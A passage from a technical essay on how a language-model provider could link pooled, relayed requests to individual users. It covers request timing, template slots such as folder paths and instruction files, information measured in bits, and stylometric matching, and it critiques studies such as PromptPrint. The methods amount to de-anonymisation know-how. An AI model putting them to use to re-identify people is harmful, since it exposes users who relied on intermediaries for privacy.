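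*What's in a Session* (2010) reached the opposite conclusion from people's web clicks. It found that no simple timeout defines a session and that no delay is really unusual for a user. Whichever view is right, return times vary too much to separate users well. For Wikipedia's desktop readers, the curve for return visits centres on about 15 hours, but one standard deviation either side covers 2.6 hours to 3.5 days. With a similar spread, a new conversation on Tuesday afternoon could have come from almost anyone who had used the service since the weekend.

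Halfaker and colleagues also needed a user identifier before they could measure the gaps between requests. For web requests without an account, they found the IP address and browser details a good enough substitute. In pooled traffic, the intermediary usually doesn't pass on either.

### Weeks: regular jobs and changing users

Programs send requests at more regular intervals than people do. Halfaker and colleagues found a spike at exactly 18 minutes in the time between visits to Wikipedia's mobile site, and traced it to a few users that were probably automated. Nixon and colleagues plotted 30 days of traffic to two popular models and found that several users of one model sent requests at regular intervals throughout.

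A provider could track a job that runs at 02:17 every night, even if each run starts a new conversation, as long as few other jobs run in the same minute. A job that runs at 02:00 would be harder to track, because programmers often schedule jobs on the hour.

New users of that model appeared gradually over the month. Many users of the other model became active at about the same time mid-month. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these may have been related accounts or coordinated applications, perhaps dividing their traffic to stay under the platform's limits. Conversations that first appear together may therefore come from one operator, but they may also come from strangers who read the same announcement.

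Departures are similarly ambiguous. If one group of conversations ends on Friday and a similar one begins on Monday, they may come from two different users, or from one user who changed a setting that the provider had relied on to link that user's conversations. If 50 of a pool's 500 users leave each month and 50 new ones join, one or two would leave and one or two would arrive on an average day, so many departures would coincide with an unrelated arrival.

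### Why a larger pool hides its users

Under the Palm–Khintchine theorem, the combination of many independent streams of events approaches a Poisson process if each stream is sparse and none dominates. In a Poisson process, events occur at random at a constant average rate, and the time since the last event does not help predict when the next will come. The pooled traffic will therefore look random even if each user's own requests are very regular or very bursty.

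Suppose the pool receives *λ* requests per second in total. As the number of users grows and each one's share shrinks towards zero, the probability that the gap between neighbouring requests exceeds *t* seconds approaches *e*^(−*λt*). This limit depends only on the total rate, not on any other property of the separate streams.

Suppose each user runs a program that checks for cheap tickets exactly every 10 minutes, starting at a random moment. With two users, the gaps between requests might alternate between 4 and 6 minutes, and the provider could easily see the two schedules. With 500 users, a request arrives every 1.2 seconds on average. The expected share of gaps longer than *t* seconds is (1 − *t*/600)^499, which is 36.8% for gaps longer than the average. A Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at random, gives *e*^(−1), which is also 36.8%. The gaps between neighbouring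 requests therefore look almost the same whether the 500 users follow exact schedules or send requests at random.

The theorem applies to stretches of time so short that any one user is unlikely to send more than one request. Over longer stretches, the pool still contains some information about individual users. In this example, the whole pattern would repeat every 10 minutes, and a provider with perfect timestamps could follow each program from one cycle to the next.

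The timing of real programs drifts and their requests wait in queues, so the provider has to allow some margin when it looks for a program's next request. Suppose each user's program sends a request every 10 minutes, and the provider looks 10 minutes after a given request, allowing five seconds either side. It should find the same program's next request, plus any requests from other users that fall in the window. On average, there would be 0.02 of these other requests with two users in the pool and 8.3 with 500.

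The same calculation works for less regular users. Suppose the *N* users in a pool each send *r* requests per second on average. If one of them sends a request, the expected rate of requests *t* seconds later is:

*h*(*t*) + (*N* − 1)*r*

How strongly the gap between two requests suggests that the same user sent both depends on how often that user sends further requests and how often everyone else in the pool sends them. Only the second rate grows with the pool, so a gap that is good evidence among a few users is weak evidence among hundreds.

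Xiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they built artificial traffic from real conversations with DeepSeek-R1. They scaled up a set of 188,986 requests about tenfold in two ways. Squeezing all the requests closer together made the traffic very bursty. Starting conversations closer together, but keeping the natural pauses within each, made the traffic even steadier than the original. They wanted to generate realistic loads for testing servers, but the second result is what one would expect from adding many separate streams.

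### A few heavy senders

The theorem assumes that no stream dominates, and production traffic often violates this. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of the 2,412 clients of one of Alibaba's general-purpose models sent 90% of its requests. DeepSeek-R1 had 25,913 clients, and the 10 largest sent half of the requests. Arrivals at DeepSeek-R1 were still close to a Poisson process for most of the day. This fits the theorem reasonably well, since the other half of the requests came from almost 26,000 small clients.

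On the more uneven model, one client's behaviour was visible in the total traffic, which became bursty on a Tuesday night at about the time a large, bursty client reached its peak. Over two days, the largest clients' request rates changed a great deal, but their burstiness and request lengths were mostly stable. A heavy automated user in a pool might therefore be recognisable, while the many light users remain hidden among one another.

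A client in this study can be a single end user or an application with many users of its own, such as a chatbot. Nixon and colleagues likewise suspect that some of their busiest "users" are proxies or programs that route requests between models. The skew in these figures is therefore mostly across accounts, and it is a poor guide to how unevenly the end users behind a single key send requests.

Users also may not act independently. If the railway cancels a train, hundreds of passengers may open the ticket assistant in the same minute. A provider that treated short gaps between requests as evidence that they came from the same person would mistake different passengers for one user.

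### Delays and schedules at the intermediary

A provider records when a request arrives, which may be well after the user pressed "send". Short queues at an intermediary obscure timing evidence mainly at the scale of seconds. A queue that delays requests by up to five seconds hides the difference between a tool that took 0.3 seconds and one that took three, but it barely changes the measured length of a developer's 1.4-minute pause, and the hours she works still show in the timestamps.

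Batching does more harm to timing evidence. An intermediary that collects its customers' documents all day and submits them at midnight hides when each customer works and puts unrelated customers' requests next to one another. Xiang and colleagues think that batches sent through the API help explain why traffic to one of Alibaba's general-purpose models is often bursty, while traffic to its role-playing model, where people type to a chatbot, is steadier.

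A relay's settings, not the user, determine how long it waits before retrying a request. If the relay sends some requests to a competitor, an hourly job may look to the provider like one that runs every two hours. An intermediary may also send requests on its own schedule. If a railway's server asks the model for a travel summary for every passenger at 06:00, the regular timing doesn't reflect any passenger's habits.

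The user's own software can change the gaps too. Codex moves long-running commands into the background, so its gaps after tool calls rarely exceed five minutes, however long the work takes. Zhu and colleagues also compared how long Codex's tools ran with how long the agent waited for them. The difference was usually about 0.13 seconds but reached 10 seconds in 1% of calls. They think these longer differences may partly reflect waits for permission to run a command.

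### No test on labelled traffic

The data for testing timing-based separation already exist. Zhu and colleagues released timestamps with pseudonymous labels for 43 developers, and Nixon and colleagues did the same for 314,970 users. A researcher could hide the labels, group the requests by timing alone, and compare the groups with the labels. No one appears to have published such a test. Nixon and colleagues rebuilt conversations only within each known user's requests, and Fang and colleagues measured gaps in conversations whose links were already recorded.

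The nearest precedent comes from digital forensics. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) cites a 2017 paper by Galbraith and Smyth that applies likelihood ratios to logs of users' events, though not to language-model traffic.

Both public datasets would be imperfect substitutes for pooled traffic from many people. The 43 developers' logs come from their own computers, so the timestamps lack the delays that an intermediary adds, and such a small pool makes separation look easier than it usually is. The larger dataset has timestamps from the company that served the requests, but a method that correctly recovered its labels might only be distinguishing applications rather than people.

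## Differences in system prompts and other text the application adds

Timing evidence weakens as a pool grows, but a phrase that appears only in one user's requests is as useful among 10,000 users as among ten. Most of the text an application adds to a request is the same for everyone. This fixed text is the template, and the application fills the gaps in it, called slots, for each request. A slot may hold the user's plan, her language, a saved note about her or the folder she is working in. The provider usually receives a request as finished text, so it has to work out where the slots are.

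### Recovering a template from its requests

Engineers who analyse system logs have a similar problem. A program may write "Reading configuration from:" thousands of times, each time with a different file path, and a log parser has to recover the fixed words from the output. *CelerLog* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser that masks obvious values such as numbers, groups similar messages with the same number of words, and compares them column by column, treating any column with several different values as a slot.

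Comparing only messages of equal length works for logs because messages from one template usually have the same length. A slot in a prompt can hold one word or three pages, so the provider needs a comparison that allows for different lengths. It can align the requests as a file-comparison program does, by finding the longest sequence of words that all of them contain in the same order. The words in that sequence are the template, and whatever lies between them is a slot.

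Here are three requests to an invented writing assistant called Quill, already aligned.

| Part | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | You are Quill, a writing assistant. Plan: free. Reply in | Same | Same |
| Slot 1 | English | English | German |
| Fixed | About the user: | Same | Same |
| Slot 2 | keeps bees in Devon | is training as a nurse | keeps bees in Devon |
| Fixed | Improve this text: | Same | Same |
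| Slot 3 | Dear landlord, the boiler has failed again. | My placement began in March. | Sehr geehrte Frau Brandt, die Waben sind da. |

Slot 2 suggests that requests 1 and 3 come from the same person, perhaps a beekeeper with a German supplier. Slot 1 alone would have suggested pairing requests 1 and 2.

The alignment missed the plan slot because all three users are on the free plan, which makes "free" look like part of the template. Shan and colleagues' parser can't find such values by comparison either. When a message has no close matches, the parser passes it to a language model, which guesses from the meaning. These guesses can be wrong. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes another log parser, gives the example of "oracle" and "ubuntu", which look like fixed product names but are user names in some logs. A provider with a busy API can wait for more requests. The first request from a paying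 subscriber would reveal the plan slot, and a slot that still hasn't varied after thousands of requests is of little use for telling users apart.

The provider can use the conversations it has already joined to test whether a slot has anything to do with the user. A value that changes with every request is probably a clock or a request number. One that stays the same throughout a conversation but never appears in another is probably a session number. The useful values appear in several conversations but not in most.

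Many templates have no such slot. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications. One of their examples is a song recommender whose only slot holds the request, such as "light music for bedtime".

### What each slot distinguishes

The most detailed public examples come from coding agents, which often run on the user's own computer and add facts about it to the request. If a developer sends Claude Code's traffic through a relay, the relay hides her network address but normally passes on the request text, which includes her operating system and folder names.

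| What varies | Documented example | What it usually distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Application version, feature or model | Cursor's chat and agent prompts; Codex's instructions for each model | Large groups of users |
| Operating system and shell (the program that runs typed commands) | Claude Code's opening message | Smaller groups |
| Project instructions | A CLAUDE.md file in the project folder | A team |
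| Personal instructions | A CLAUDE.md file in the user's home folder; Codex's `developer_instructions` setting | Often one user |
| Connected tools | A weather service in a Codex user's settings | One user or one team |
| Folder paths | Codex's working directory; Claude Code's memory location | Often one user on one computer |

Many users share the same plan or version of an application, while fewer usually share a language or time zone. None of these is likely to isolate a user in a big pool.

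Claude Code takes standing instructions from two kinds of CLAUDE.md file, project and personal. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, teams share the project file through git, a system for tracking changes to code. A provider that used a distinctive project file to identify a single user would therefore count the whole team as one person. The personal file loads in every project by default, so it could link a developer's conversations about unrelated work.

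Folder paths are more specific. Bolin prints the message in which Codex describes his computer, and the working directory is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`. The last part of the path helps separate his requests from other users', since few other people will have a folder called `codex5` in the same place. The second part, `mbolin`, contains his surname, so a provider could also use it to identify him. A provider that wanted only to separate users could replace the path with a keyed hash before comparing requests.

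Claude Code also adds the current git branch and recent commits (saved changes) when a session starts. This information goes out of date as the developer works, but sessions started a day apart may still list some of the same commits. A colleague's sessions on the same code could also list many of them.

Retrieved files are harder to classify. A document from a company's private files may indicate that a request came from one team, while a help page that an application retrieves for thousands of people is more like part of the template.

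System prompts also vary between API customers. Wang and colleagues found that cache hits between different users of Alibaba's service were rare, and inferred that users tend to write their own system prompts. In relay traffic, the system prompt should therefore be a good first guide to which application sent a request, but it can't distinguish the people using that application. The study's records also predate the spread of coding agents, which send the same long prompt from many customers' computers.

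### How much a value is worth

The provider can compare slots by measuring their values in bits. A value that appears in a share *p* of requests gives

log₂(1/*p*) bits.

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. A value found in half of requests gives 1 bit, and one found in an eighth gives 3. Picking one user out of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

Suppose Quill has 1,000 users who all send the same number of requests.

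| Value in the request | Users who have it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | 250 | 2.0 |
| Central European time | 60 | 4.1 |
| Replies in German | 50 | 4.3 |
| A saved note nobody else has | 1 | 10.0 |

Bits express the likelihood ratios used for timing as base-2 logarithms. The one-minute gap in a chat multiplied the odds by 32, which is 5 bits. If a user's value never changes, a match between two requests multiplies the odds that they share a user by roughly 1/*p*.

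The bits from different slots can't simply be added when their values are correlated. Most people who want replies in German, for example, live in the Central European time zone. If 45 of the 50 users who want German do, the two values together narrow the 1,000 users to 45, which is 4.5 bits. Adding the bits for each value separately would give 8.4 bits and wrongly suggest that about 3 users remain. Once the provider knows the language, the time zone adds less than a fifth of a bit.

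The correct sum uses the share of the second value among requests that already have the first:

bits(*A* and *B*) = log₂(1/P(*A*)) + log₂(1/P(*B* given *A*))

Coding agents can add two pieces of text that carry nearly the same identifying information. By default, Claude Code's system prompt includes the location of its memory folder, which is named after the path of the code repository. The conversation then opens with the working directory. If the developer started Claude Code at the top of the repository, the second path adds almost nothing to the first. A provider that counted each path as 10 bits would get a total of 20 and wrongly conclude that it could identify one user among a million.

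Even 10 independent bits aren't enough to establish that two requests came from the same user in a pool of this size. The odds that a second request comes from a given user start at 1 to 999, and 10 bits raise them only to about even, because on average one other user would match by chance. Another 5 bits would raise them to about 33 to 1. A note known to be unique is better evidence, but the provider can't be sure that a note is unique before it has separated the users.

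Heavy senders also distort the measure. If the beekeeper sent half of all Quill's requests, her note would have a *p* of one half and a value of 1 bit, even though nobody else had it. Counting conversations instead of requests would reduce this error when the heavy use comes from long conversations.

### Why the variable text comes last

Prompt caches reuse only matching openings, so intermediaries have a reason to put slots late in a prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that its cache needs a match of at least 1,024 tokens. Two users therefore can't share cache entries if an application puts the user's name at token 50, but they can share almost the whole template if the name comes at the end.

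The guide's prices for GPT-5.2 are $1.75 per million input tokens and $0.175 per million cached input tokens. Without caching, a 3,000-token template would cost $5,250 over a million requests. If all but the template's last few dozen tokens were cached for every request, it would cost about $610.

Published prompts follow this layout. Sun and colleagues also examined the opening text of 17 public coding-agent prompts: one from Claude Code, seven from Cursor and nine from OpenCode, an open-source agent. They looked for values the program fills in when it runs, such as a date, a home folder, an operating system version or the state of a git repository. Fifteen of the 17 openings contained none.

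In the other two, both from Cursor, the first value came very late, after 2,952 fixed tokens out of 3,019 in one and 7,077 out of 7,165 in the other. The researchers describe both as more than 98% of the way through, though the first is 97.8%.

The count depends on what qualifies as a filled-in value. Many prompts use labels in angle brackets to mark where a user's question or other material will go, and these labels are the same on every run. A scan that treated these labels as variable would have classified 15 of the 17 prompts as variable, reversing the result.

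Sun and colleagues chose prompts that happened to be public, and each variant appears once, so the corpus can't show how many users send each one. It also covers only the text before the user's request, and a prompt with no filled-in values in its opening may be followed by a message full of them. Claude Code, for example, has moved some values from its system prompt to the conversation. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, the system prompt included the working directory and details of the computer. In the current version, these arrive in the conversation, and developers who build on Claude Code can move the memory location there too, so the provider still receives the same facts a little later in the request.

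Some intermediaries may remove user-specific details. A developer who blogs as sankalp took all user-specific text out of his application's system prompt so that its users could share a cache. If an application doesn't send that text elsewhere in its requests, the provider can't use it to tell users apart.

Where the details remain, their order can help the provider sort them. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) lists the fixed system prompt and tools first, then the project's CLAUDE.md file, then details of the session, then the conversation, so the text moves from what everyone shares to what is specific to one conversation. Two requests that differ in the first part probably come from different versions of the program. If they first differ after an identical project file, they probably come from the same project.

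Intermediaries sometimes mark where the fixed text ends. To use Anthropic's cache, a request must include a marker at the end of the reusable part. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer split a system prompt into fixed instructions and changing details, such as a customer's support ticket, and sends them as separate blocks. When the traffic goes through a gateway, the toolkit sends a single block, so in pooled traffic the provider may have to find the boundary by aligning the text of different requests.

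### Variants that mislead

A difference between two prompts may have nothing to do with who sent them. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a different version of a product. If Quill assigns each user to one of two prompts for a month, the variant gives the provider 1 bit of information about the user's identity for that month. If Quill picks a prompt at random for each conversation, the variant gives no such information, and a provider that assumed each user kept the same prompt would mistake one user for two.

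Updates can also cause one developer's requests to carry different system prompts. Claude Code downloads new versions in the background but applies them only when the user next starts it, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for Claude Code. A developer can therefore have sessions from the old and new versions open at the same time. By default, a conversation resumed after an update also keeps its old prompt until a summary replaces the history.

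The amount of information a version provides also changes during an update. A version used by 90% of requests on Monday provides 0.15 bits, but if only 5% still use it on Friday, it provides 4.3 bits. A provider has to measure shares over the period in which the two requests arrived, or it will badly misjudge how informative a match is.

The text an application adds can also change when the same user switches features or devices. Codex's instructions change when its user switches models, and Claude Code's sub-agents have their own system prompts and tools. A developer with a laptop and an office computer may have two folder paths, two operating systems and two sets of connected tools. Those differences all come from using two computers, so counting them separately would make the case for two users look far stronger than it is.

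The provider can allow for such changes by estimating the probability *s* that a user keeps the same value. A match then multiplies the odds of a link by *s*/*p*, and a mismatch multiplies them by about (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*). For a value with a 5% share (*p* = 0.05) that users keep 90% of the time (*s* = 0.9), a match multiplies the odds by 18 and a mismatch divides them by about 9.5. If *s* were exactly 1, a single mismatch would rule out a link, which is too strict for values that change when a user switches computers.

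Changes in the added text can help link a user's conversations when they happen partway through one. After a Codex user switches folders, for example, the history contains both the old path and the new one, so the provider can connect both to one user and use either to find her other conversations. This fails if other users have the same paths. A company may run its agents in identical cloud containers that all start in a folder called `/workspace`, and a provider that linked conversations by that path would merge everyone who used the containers.

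## Writing style and recurring tasks

Even when an application adds the same text to every user's requests, the provider receives the words each user typed. Two properties of those words can link a user's conversations. The first is style, which includes the words she prefers, how she punctuates and what she habitually misspells. The second is her task signature, which is what she keeps working on or asking about, such as a codebase, a client, a course or an illness.

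Suppose a trainee nurse using the writing assistant Quill types "pls fix this reflection on my ward placement" on Monday and "pls shorten, its for my placement mentor" on Thursday. Both messages contain "pls" and mention the placement. On Friday she types "pls make this less angry, its to my landlord", and only her style connects it to the others. A classmate shares her task but writes in a different style, asking Quill to "kindly improve" a report on his own placement.

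### Turning a prompt into numbers

To compare thousands of prompts, a provider has to turn each one into a list of numbers. The simplest way is to count words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives a word more weight if it occurs often in this prompt and less weight if many other prompts contain it. A common version is:

weight(*w*, *d*) = ln(1 + count of *w* in *d*) × ln(*N* / *n*)

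Here *w* is the word, *d* the prompt, *N* the number of prompts in the collection and *n* the number that contain *w*. The provider can then compare two prompts, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the prompts have no words in common and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions. Suppose Quill's traffic contains 1,000 prompts.

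| Word | Prompts that contain it | ln(*N* / *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| improve | 500 | 0.7 |
| please | 100 | 2.3 |
| shorten | 50 | 3.0 |
| placement | 10 | 4.6 |
| boiler | 5 | 5.3 |

Rare words dominate the similarity score between two prompts, and most rare words in a prompt concern its subject. Reduced to their main words, "please improve placement" and "please shorten placement" score 0.86. "Please improve placement" and "please improve boiler" score only 0.19, although they also share two of their three words. A habit such as writing "please" counts for little unless few other people have it.

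Character n-grams apply the same weighting to short runs of characters instead of words. The four-character runs in "recieve" are "reci", "ecie", "ciev" and "ieve", and "receive" contains none of them. Character n-grams also capture punctuation, spacing and word endings.

A provider can also measure stylometric features, which are general properties of the text such as average word length or the share of characters that are punctuation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave a language model a dozen of these features, including a readability score and the proportion of words that occur only once, to help it judge who wrote a news article. Half of the test articles came from the target author. Without a stored database of authors, the method reached an F1 score of at most 0.645. F1 combines the share of accepted articles that were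 by the target author with the share of the target author's articles that were accepted. Comparing embeddings scored about 0.51, roughly the same as random guessing. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67 on the usual definition of F1, so the features helped only modestly. News articles are also far longer than most prompts.

Embeddings come from a neural network that has learned to place similar texts close together. Its training determines which texts count as similar. A general-purpose embedding puts "pls shorten this" near "kindly condense the following" because they mean the same thing, and so discards much of the style. A network for style embeddings is trained on many texts by known authors to place each author's texts near one another.

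Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, showed how general-purpose and style embeddings differ by randomly shuffling the words of each text. Accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 38.5% to 36.0% with MiniLM, a general-purpose embedding, but from 71.0% to 20.5% with LUAR, a style embedding. So MiniLM had relied almost entirely on which words were present, while LUAR had also relied on their order.

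Style embeddings can work with little text to compare. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports a test with 81 candidate authors and one reference text from each. The style model LUAR ranked the right author first 45% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance. Another version of LUAR and four other style models scored between 23% and 35%.

### Recognising users by their first prompts

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested how well such methods work on prompts. The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website where people could use OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing the text. WildChat has no user accounts, so they treated each hashed IP address as one user.

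The dataset included only the first message of each conversation, because people in longer exchanges tend to pick up the model's wording. It was also limited to English messages of 10 to 2,000 characters and excluded any that consisted only of code or a web address. This left 1,034 users with 20 prompts each, or 20,680 prompts. Half of the prompts were no longer than 98 characters, or about 18 words.

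In each round of testing, the researchers set aside a fifth of the users as strangers. For each of the roughly 828 other users, they used 16 prompts to train the system, two to tune it and two to test it. The system had to identify which of these users wrote each test prompt. A random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time.

For each user, the ensemble in the table takes a weighted average of the probabilities from two of the other methods, with a weight of 0.7 for the embedding method and 0.3 for word frequencies.

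| Method | Right user ranked first | Right user in top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 64.2% | 79.3% | 0.42 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 63.0% | 76.6% | 0.38 |
| Character n-grams | 54.2% | 66.0% | 0.45 |
| General-purpose embeddings | 52.4% | 65.0% | 0.46 |
| Ten style features | 24.9% | 38.3% | 0.68 |

These scores are high for such short texts, but they depend on having enough prompts from each user. Among all 1,034 users, matching word frequencies identified the right user 62.3% of the time with 20 prompts per user and 38.7% with five. With 100 users and 20 prompts each, accuracy was 76.9%. The test did not include people who used the chatbot only a few times.

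A provider with unlabelled pooled traffic also lacks the 16 prompts known to be from the same user that the system was given, and would have to build such a profile from other evidence, such as conversations that share a folder path. The 64.2% is therefore the accuracy of adding a prompt to a profile that is already correct, when the prompt's author is certain to have one.

In real traffic, some prompts come from people the provider has no profile for. A method can screen these out by accepting a prompt only if its similarity to a profile exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine prompts. The equal error rate measures how well a method handles this tradeoff. It is the error at the threshold where the share of strangers' prompts accepted equals the share of genuine prompts rejected. A coin flip would give 0.5, so 0.38 for word frequencies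 and 0.42 for the ensemble are weak results. At a threshold that lets in only 1% of strangers' prompts, the word-frequency method accepts just 16.6% of genuine ones.

Patel and colleagues compared a genuine user's prompt only with that user's own profile, but gave a stranger's prompt its best score against any of about 828 profiles. A stranger therefore had many chances to resemble someone. This is a fair test for a provider deciding whether a prompt belongs to any of its existing groups, but it is too severe for deciding whether two particular conversations share an author. The researchers do not report a test of that simpler question.

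### Repeated prompts and nearby dates

Two features of the test may have inflated the accuracy. Patel and colleagues list no filter that removes repeated prompts, and they don't mention using test prompts written later than the training prompts.

WildChat contains many repeats. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports that about 520,000 of 990,000 conversations remained after near-duplicates were removed from the full collection. According to *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), a small number of users contribute many of the similar prompts.

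Patel and colleagues may have selected many of those users, because they ranked people by number of prompts sent and took those at the top. Someone who sends the same 50 words every time and changes only the last three is easy to identify from word frequencies. Suppose 30% of users did this and the system recognised 95% of their prompts, but only 50% of everyone else's. Overall accuracy would be 63.5%, close to the reported result, although the system would be right only half the time for people who write each prompt afresh.

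These shares are invented. Repeats can also lower accuracy, because the system will confuse users with one another if many of them send the same template. Only a rerun without the repeats would show which effect was larger.

The dates matter because people often ask several questions about the same thing in one sitting. If a student opens three conversations about one essay on the same evening, a random split can put two in the training set and the third in the test set. The system then only has to match the essay, which is much easier than recognising the student a month later.

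Patel and colleagues argue that using IP addresses as labels makes their result a lower bound, since some addresses serve several people and some people change address. Both do add errors to the labels. But if a person's address changes every week, each label covers only one week of that person's prompts, and perhaps a single project, so the prompts under that label are more alike.

Short-lived addresses seem to be common in WildChat. After removing addresses that looked shared, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) still had 1.8 million addresses for 2.5 million conversations in a later, larger release. Some of those addresses belong to people who visited once, but others probably belong to people who came back under a new address. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates and tested only on later conversations, so their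 benchmark avoids both main problems.

### A large difference in the wrong direction

The ten style features in the test were average word length, vocabulary richness, average sentence length, and the shares of punctuation, very common words, nouns, verbs, adjectives, capitals and digits. Matching on these features identified the right user only 24.9% of the time. But they had by far the highest score on another measure, *d*′, and Patel and colleagues took this as evidence that each user's style is distinctive in the population but too inconsistent to recognise in a single prompt.

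The measure compares the scores of genuine prompts with those of strangers' prompts:

*d*′ = |*μ*_g − *μ*_s| / √(½(*σ*_g² + *σ*_s²))

Here *μ*_g and *μ*_s are the averages of the two sets of scores, and *σ*_g and *σ*_s are their standard deviations. The vertical bars discard the sign, so *d*′ is equally large whether genuine prompts score much higher or much lower than strangers' prompts.

Another measure in the paper, the AUC, keeps the sign. It is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen stranger's. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, then

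AUC = Φ(±*d*′ / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The style features had a *d*′ of 0.950. With a plus sign, this formula gives an AUC of 0.75, and with a minus sign, 0.25. The paper reports 0.276, so genuine prompts usually scored lower than strangers' prompts did.

The uneven scoring would explain this. 828 people described by only ten numbers will not differ much, so a stranger's prompt will nearly always be very close to somebody's profile. A genuine prompt has to be close to its own writer's profile, which is harder because one extra noun in an 18-word message changes the share of nouns by more than five percentage points.

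The same reversal appeared when the researchers rewrote every test prompt. The ensemble's accuracy fell and its AUC dropped to 0.236, yet its *d*′ rose from 0.471 to 0.967. The high *d*′ is therefore no evidence that users have distinctive styles. The 24.9% accuracy is some evidence, since it is more than 200 times chance, although repeated prompts would inflate it too.

### Topic and style are hard to pull apart

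Word frequencies did better than general-purpose embeddings in the *PromptPrint* test. Patel and colleagues conclude that a user's wording identifies her, rather than what she wants. But word frequencies also depend on what she wants. The trainee nurse, for example, might write "placement" in half of her prompts because placements are part of her work.

The researchers altered the test prompts to look for the source of the signal. Replacing up to 30% of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms left accuracy at 64.1%. The nouns and verbs were unchanged, so this test cannot show whether the system relied on topic words. Swapping 30% of the letters for lookalikes from other alphabets reduced accuracy to 56.4%.

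When a language model paraphrased the whole prompt, accuracy fell to 42.9%. That was still two-thirds of the earlier accuracy and over 350 times what chance would produce, so the paper overstates the effect when it describes the fingerprint as vanishing entirely. Some original words probably survived the paraphrase, but much of the remaining accuracy most likely came from the content, which the paraphrase was meant to preserve.

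Accuracy rose from 57.2% with the 5,000 most common words and word pairs to 65.9% with the 100,000 most common. The added terms are rarer, and a rare term is more likely to be the name of a drug or software library than a habit of speech, though it could also be part of a repeated template.

Style embeddings have the same difficulty. People tend to write repeatedly about the same subjects, so a network that learns to match texts by one author can succeed by matching topics. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a remedy by Wegmann and colleagues, who trained a network on Reddit posts. They paired each author's post with a contrasting post by someone else from the same conversation, so that the topics were roughly the same and the network had to find some other difference. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025)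 describes another approach, which trains on near-exact paraphrases that vary in 40 known features of style. According to that paper, whether style and content can be separated at all is still an open question.

A match on topic can be as useful as a match on style to a provider that only wants to separate users. While the nurse's placement lasts, the names of her ward and mentor may link her conversations better than "pls" does. If these names appear in 60% of her conversations and 0.2% of those in the pool, a match multiplies the odds of a link by 300, which is the ratio *s*/*p* from the comparison of template slots.

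When her placement ends, the names disappear from her conversations. If the provider still expects them 60% of the time, each conversation without them divides the odds that she wrote it by 2.5. Her conversations about a new job would then look like another person's, and the provider would make a false split. It could reduce this error by lowering *s* as the gap between conversations grows, so that a missing topic counts for less after three months than after three days.

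A shared task can also cause a false merge. If 30 students on the same course ask for help with the same assignment, their prompts will contain the same rare words. Style is most useful here because everyone has the same subject, so any remaining differences are more likely to come from the writers. Style could also connect the nurse's old and new work, but her messages are so short that the evidence would build up slowly.

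### How much people change

Style can link conversations weeks apart only if a person's writing habits last and differ from other people's. Longitudinal studies have found good evidence that habits last, but the evidence that they differ enough is weaker.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used a version of WildChat that divides each opening message into the request and the expression around it. In "i need a template email for school", the request is the email and the expression is "i need". The researchers followed 2,032 long-term users, each with at least 10 conversations over at least 15 days, and counted a request or expression as new if its embedding was far enough from all of that user's earlier ones. After *i* conversations, the average numbers of different kinds were close to:

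requests = 0.645*i* + 0.898

expressions = 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, the average user had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of expression. The exact counts depend on how different a message must be to count as new, but the researchers found the same pattern with stricter and looser limits.

The first formula also gives a rough measure of how often tasks recur. About 65% of new conversations brought a new kind of request, so about 35% resembled something the user had asked before. The study left out pasted material, such as an essay to edit, which may contain a client's name or mention a recurring project. A provider that reads the whole message might therefore find more links than the study did.

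Users did not converge on a common way of writing prompts. The average distance between a user's consecutive expressions was 0.08 to 0.11, compared with about 0.156 between different users' expressions. This gap is small, and averages don't show how much the two sets of distances overlap.

The word "please" illustrates how much a single habit can help identify a user. About 17% of the long-term users wrote it in their first five conversations. It appeared in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% of everyone else's and about 7% overall. If the provider knows that a user began this way, finding "please" in a new conversation multiplies the odds that it is hers by about four, which is 2 bits of information. Opening with "hi" provides about 4 bits by the same calculation, but only 3% of users started out doing it. A provider would need several such habits, preferably unrelated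 ones, to pick one user out of hundreds.

The same person can also write differently for different purposes. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found that people worded requests for emotional support differently from their other requests. The difference was nearly twice that between random groups of their conversations. When 246 WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their expressions changed about as much as those of new users. If other users behave similarly, a provider that releases a new model may find it harder to match a user's conversations from before and after the release.

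Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months and concluded that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and many templated requests that look like API traffic. WildChat may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary chatbot users, but pooled API traffic may contain similar templates.

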